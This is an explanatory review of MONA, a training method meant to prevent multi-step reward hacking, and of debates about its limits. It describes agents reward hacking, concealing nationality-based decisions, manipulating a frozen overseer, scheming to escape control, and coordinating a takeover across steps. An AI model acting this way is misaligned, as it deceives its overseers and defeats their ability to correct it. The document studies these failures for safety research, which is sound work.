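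The learned overseer also relies on information that MONA is meant to work without. It consists of two simple classifiers, which predict how likely a move is to be part of intended behavior and how likely it is to be part of a hack. The agent's reward is the first prediction minus the second. Training the second classifier requires someone who can already recognize hacks, and a developer who can do that could penalize them under ordinary RL. The experiment therefore does not test MONA against hacks that nobody can recognize.

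Heath concludes that the main challenge now is to build learned approval that keeps enough foresight to be useful. That may be right, but the low success rate is not yet evidence that learned approval is inadequate. Most results come from a single random seed, and longer training might improve performance or bring the hacking back.

### Letting a trusted model learn which advice to take

Another way to improve the overseer is to let it learn from experience. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed having a weaker but more trusted model make the decisions, with advice from a stronger, untrusted one. The stronger model would earn reward when the weaker one approved of its advice, whether or not the advice worked. The weaker model could learn which kinds of advice led to success.

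Shah argued that if developers train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it will learn to accept all the stronger model's advice and will no longer constrain the stronger model. If they don't train it, and reward the stronger model only for being convincing, he thought they would probably lose much of the benefit of RL. He called the first problem "pretty fatal" and was less sure of the second. He also thought this approach would reduce capability more than MONA does, since only the weaker model could act as the agent.

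The commenter answered that the weaker model could not keep accepting every suggestion. If every suggestion earned full reward, the stronger model would have no reason to make good ones and would drift into "impressive sounding nonsense". The weaker model would then do badly and have to become selective again, so that only advice it could recognize as promising would earn reward.

This is a fair reply to the claim that the weaker model would accept everything, but the proposal still fails. A model that learns from results which suggestions to accept is learning to predict reward. Ordinary RL often uses such a predictor, called a critic, to pass information about later rewards back to earlier actions. The commenter acknowledged that the final reward would "leak" into the stronger model through the weaker one's predictions. If a baffling suggestion reliably scored well, the weaker model would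 learn to approve it without understanding why.

Another participant pointed out that with no training of the weaker model, the scheme is essentially MONA, because the stronger model would learn to anticipate the weaker model's questions and preferences. With a little training, the weaker model would end up somewhere between its original values and the pursuit of reward, and nobody could guarantee where. The participant was willing to try this if MONA performed poorly without it, and the commenter agreed that the idea was best kept as a backup.

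## Whether the unwanted incentives come back

MONA protects against multi-step reward hacking only if approval does not depend on an action's actual results. Developers will be tempted to relax this rule, because an overseer who sees results makes fewer mistakes. Even if they keep to it, an agent might pursue long-term goals that its training never rewarded. Either way, the agent could again have a reason to use one step to prepare a hack in a later one.

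### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | What the agent can influence to win it |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Their view of whether the action would help them |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without watching what it does | Their opinion of the current action |
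| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | The predictor's forecast |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward they get | Their own later actions |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Everything that happens later in the simulation |
| Has the agent finish the task in reality and repeats ordinary RL's calculations | Everything that happens later in reality |

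An overseer who asks "would this help me finish?" can approve only plans they could carry out themselves, which is very safe but limits what the agent can achieve. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to estimate how useful an action would be if the agent, not the overseer, continued the task, since people can judge plans they could not have made. Their main experiments used the second kind of approval.

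Outcomes affect the agent's incentives when the overseer finishes the task and uses the resulting reward. The agent gains nothing from a hack the overseer would almost never complete, but it can set up a hack and nudge the overseer into completing it unknowingly. If the agent itself finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much like those of ordinary RL. Real simulators are incomplete, so the agent at least has no reason to learn hacks that depend on what they leave out. Farquhar and colleagues think developers could just as well use ordinary RL inside the simulator.

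In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers the simulated results of an AI's actions to reduce flattery, a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to address flattery in other ways, because feedback based on results can bring back multi-step hacking.

### Letting a frozen model finish the task

They demonstrated the danger in Loan Applications, the task in which an agent rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then makes a decision from the rewritten text. This time, approval for the rewritten text came from letting a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, make the decision. If $\mu$ is the frozen model's policy, the approval for action $a$ at step $i$ is

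$$r^{A}(s_i, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big(\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} r(s_j, a_j)\Big)$$

where $\mu$ chooses all the later actions. Adding the immediate reward gives the same objective as ordinary RL without discounting, except that another model takes over after the current step. The agent can no longer gain by cooperating with its future self, but it can gain by steering the frozen model.

A correct decision in this task earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Cash flow gives the right answer 70% of the time, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that uses it can reach 1. With approval from the frozen model, the agent quickly learned to use nationality again. The team confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality by changing only that detail on each application.

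This result complicates the theorem that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert. Letting the expert finish the task would provide the returns that the theorem assumes, but the experiment shows that doing so can give the agent a reason to manipulate the expert. A participant in the LessWrong thread, who had worked on MONA, saw a similar risk in an earlier idea of their own. They had suggested rewarding a strong model for how well a weaker one does after taking over its reasoning. This would tie training more closely to real results, but the strong model might manipulate the weaker one into a multi-step hack.

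If a frozen model can complete the hack, the original hack may not have needed two trained steps either. To check, the team had a frozen model make the decisions on the agents' rewritten applications and measured what share of the reward was lost. The MONA agent lost about 50%. The ordinary RL agent lost little at first, but later lost a similar share. Ordinary RL had apparently begun by exploiting decisions that an untrained model would make anyway, then found a better hack that required both steps to work together.

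The later hack is clearly multi-step, while Farquhar and colleagues call the early one "single-step". MONA removed the incentive for both, because the reward came after the rewriting step and MONA gave that step no credit for it. So MONA can also prevent a hack that takes only one trained action, if the reward comes later.

### Forecasts that are too good

In their January 2025 forum post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah included prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval. A commenter objected that people often can't interpret a market's forecast. The commenter said that perhaps no single person would understand the agent's strategy, or traders might correctly guess that it would lead to whatever counted as a good outcome without knowing how. A co-author replied that the paper already discussed this, and agreed that with a prediction market it was no longer accurate to say that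 individual humans understood the strategy.

The paper's discussion uses Loan Applications as its example. Traders who notice that a rewritten application still reveals nationality might predict a high reward without mentioning that the designers would object. The overseer would see only a favorable forecast and approve the hack. In April 2025, the authors went further and wrote that the overseer must not use a highly accurate simulator of the future, "like a prediction market", to predict an outcome and then rate it.

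This is a concession that keeping real outcomes out of the approval is not enough. The theorem about an ideal overseer shows why. It assumes an overseer that knows the highest return available from every state. If the observed reward is flawed, that return may come from a hack. The overseer would then approve each step of the hack without ever seeing an outcome, and the agent would learn the same behavior as a perfect ordinary RL agent. An overseer that predicts reward accurately is therefore dangerous unless it also understands why a plan earns that reward and whether people would want the result.

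The April revision of the paper still lists prediction markets as a possible source of approval in one section and warns about them in another. The two passages are compatible if someone has to understand the reasons for a forecast. A research team can explain its reasoning, but a market may provide only a price. This requirement limits how far developers can reduce MONA's capability loss by hiring better forecasters.

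### A mistaken explanation for the loan result

The authors also corrected their account of Loan Applications in April 2025. In one run, they had accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The result was almost indistinguishable from the original. The ordinary RL agent still used nationality to decide without openly mentioning it.

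The authors now suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, perhaps because ordinary safety training had discouraged open bias. If it almost never mentioned nationality, it had little chance to discover that doing so would increase its reward. The original experiment had seemed to show instead that the penalty taught the agent to hide what it was doing. The authors also cite Arditi and colleagues, who found hidden reasoning in a variant of the task with no monitor.

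Simulations in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* make this explanation more plausible. Once training finds a high-reward action, later learning tends to move towards it, and a model's initial habits can become stronger when they don't affect the reward. In the flipped run, however, they did affect it, because open mention earned a higher reward. The part about safety training remains speculation, and comparing models with and without that training would test it directly.

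The correction does not affect the main comparison. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to use nationality and the model trained with MONA did not, and changing the nationality on the applications confirmed both findings. But the experiment no longer shows that training against a monitor causes concealment. The revised paper still advises against ordinary RL over whole tasks for any system trained with a monitor-like reward, unless developers can tolerate hidden reasoning. That advice may be sound, but it now looks too narrow, because concealment can appear without any penalty. The revised paper gives the example of a model that developers first train not to reason openly about deception and then train on tasks that reward deception. Such a model might deceive without ever writing about it.

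The correction also shows that this task provides little evidence about approval. The monitor's score was the only approval in the original setup, and it hardly affected the ordinary RL agent even with its sign reversed. MONA's good result therefore seems to come almost entirely from giving the rewriting step no credit for the later decision.

### Long-term goals from short-term training

In *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether short-sighted training makes agents safer. Ngo argued that if an overseer approves actions that serve a distant goal, an agent trained to maximize immediate approval may learn to reason about distant consequences in order to choose those actions.

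Ngo also doubted that approval had any basic advantage over reward. An overseer who could give perfect approval could also give perfect rewards, at least when the agent has few possible actions. Approval also requires people to work out the consequences of possible plans, which ordinary RL leaves to the agent, and the agent can still manipulate those people.

A commenter accepted much of this, including that short-sighted training probably won't produce short-sighted thinking in a generally intelligent system. But the commenter thought that a small error in a reward could create an incentive for catastrophe, while a small error in approval probably would not. For example, if an agent tried to take over the world to collect more berries, its overseer would disapprove. The commenter expected Ngo to answer that an overseer could withhold reward just as easily, and replied that people are better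 at giving approval. The commenter was defending MONA's incentives with this argument, and did not settle what the agent will want.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their forum post, writing that "there are no guarantees", and credit Ngo's post as a main source of the concern. They describe two ways MONA could fail. The steps that lead to a disastrous hack might each look best to the overseer, or the agent might reason about its own goals and choose an action that commits its future selves to those goals. RL would not reward the agent for making such a commitment, but it might select for a kind of agent that does well for other reasons and also thinks the commitment is a good idea. They do not think this will necessarily happen.

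A commenter compared the problem to an economic model in which each generation maximizes its own welfare and does not inherently value the welfare of later generations, but may still want to restrict their choices. A MONA co-author hoped that a good overseer would keep such conflicts small, but agreed that a bad enough one might not.

Steven Byrnes raised a related worry in July 2025, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. Byrnes argues that when rewards depend only on visible behavior, an AI learns to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well. It may then scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. Byrnes rejects MONA as a solution mainly because it makes AI less capable. Byrnes's secondary concern is that training meant to produce only short-term desires might also produce long-term ones.

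Shah replied that even ordinary RL rewards actions within a limited period. An AI should want to seek power only if that brings reward within the period, and current periods are too short for this. MONA shortens them further, which was why Shah wanted to use it. Shah thought that if accidental long-term desires were the main objection, Byrnes should conclude that this "might happen", not that the approach "is doomed". Byrnes agreed and moved the point to a footnote.

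Byrnes did not change position on the broader question, arguing that people make plans that take decades and judge them by how good the imagined results seem, with no fixed link to the delays between their past actions and rewards. For example, Byrnes's ten-year-old son had a 30-year career plan. The argument concerned a future AI that learns somewhat as the brain does, and Byrnes made weaker claims about language models. Byrnes also credited MONA-like features of current training with limiting the damage, but warned that developers may give them up for more capability.

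Shah's argument is about the behavior that training reinforces, while Byrnes's is about how an agent applies what it has learned to new situations, so both can be right. A short reward period gives an agent no reason to develop a ten-year plan, but it doesn't remove the ability to form one. Language models also learn about long-term planning from human writing before RL begins.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to want things beyond the episode, which motivates scheming. He includes in this any training that uses short episodes to encourage long-term optimization. MONA fits this description closely, since it treats each step as its own episode and rewards the step for its expected usefulness later.

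The gridworld run in which MONA removed an existing hack is only partly relevant here. Farquhar and colleagues used exact approval and ran three trials, with broadly similar results. MONA could replace the hack because the agent kept performing it during training and earned less than it would have by behaving as intended. MONA would have nothing to correct in an agent that behaved well throughout training while holding a long-term goal.

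### Which motives MONA favors

According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), MONA might make some dangerous motives less likely. Suppose one AI wants high reward for the whole episode, and another wants only the most credit for its current action. When ordinary RL gives one undiscounted reward at the end, every action gets the same credit and the two AIs behave identically. MONA credits each action separately, so it favors the AI that cares only about the current action. Such an AI may be safer, because a single action is almost never enough to take over the world.

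Redwood suggests that developers could then set the approval close to zero when they deploy the AI, and tell it that each action will again get credit for the final reward. The AI would cooperate with itself across steps and be as useful as one trained by ordinary RL. This would avoid much of the loss of capability from MONA, but also restore the incentive MONA is designed to remove.

The safety benefit would then depend on the AI failing to coordinate a takeover across separate actions, and Redwood finds that only slightly reassuring. When choosing an early action, the AI would have to trust that it would reward that action later, once it controlled the reward system, and at each step it might prefer to leave the risk to other steps. But rewarding earlier actions would take almost no resources by then, so even slight concern for them might be enough motivation. Redwood also notes that MONA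 may produce an AI with a mixture of other drives instead of one that cares only about its current action.

Schemers are harder for MONA to deter. They want influence to serve a long-term goal, so they have a reason to do well under any training rule, including MONA. Redwood thinks training might weaken scheming if the extra reasoning that scheming requires never proves useful. But if an AI has mostly short-term goals and a few long-term ones, the long-term goals may prevail when it reflects on its goals, because a short-term goal gives the AI little reason to preserve that goal.

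Training can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Its selection term is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

In RL, $z$ measures how strongly a trait appears in a piece of behavior, and $w$ measures how strongly training favors that behavior. The bars denote averages, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the average trait due to selection. A trait spreads if it tends to accompany behavior that training favors. MONA favors behavior with high immediate reward and approval. If agents that aim for distant results also tend to propose steps that overseers like, MONA could make that aim more common even though no step gets credit for a distant result.

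Redwood Research suggests that training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more situations, so it might also favor a single goal that applies in every context, such as seeking reward. MONA changes how far reward travels back through a task but not how varied the tasks are. An agent trained with MONA on many kinds of work could therefore still learn the general strategy of finding out what its overseer approves of and supplying it.
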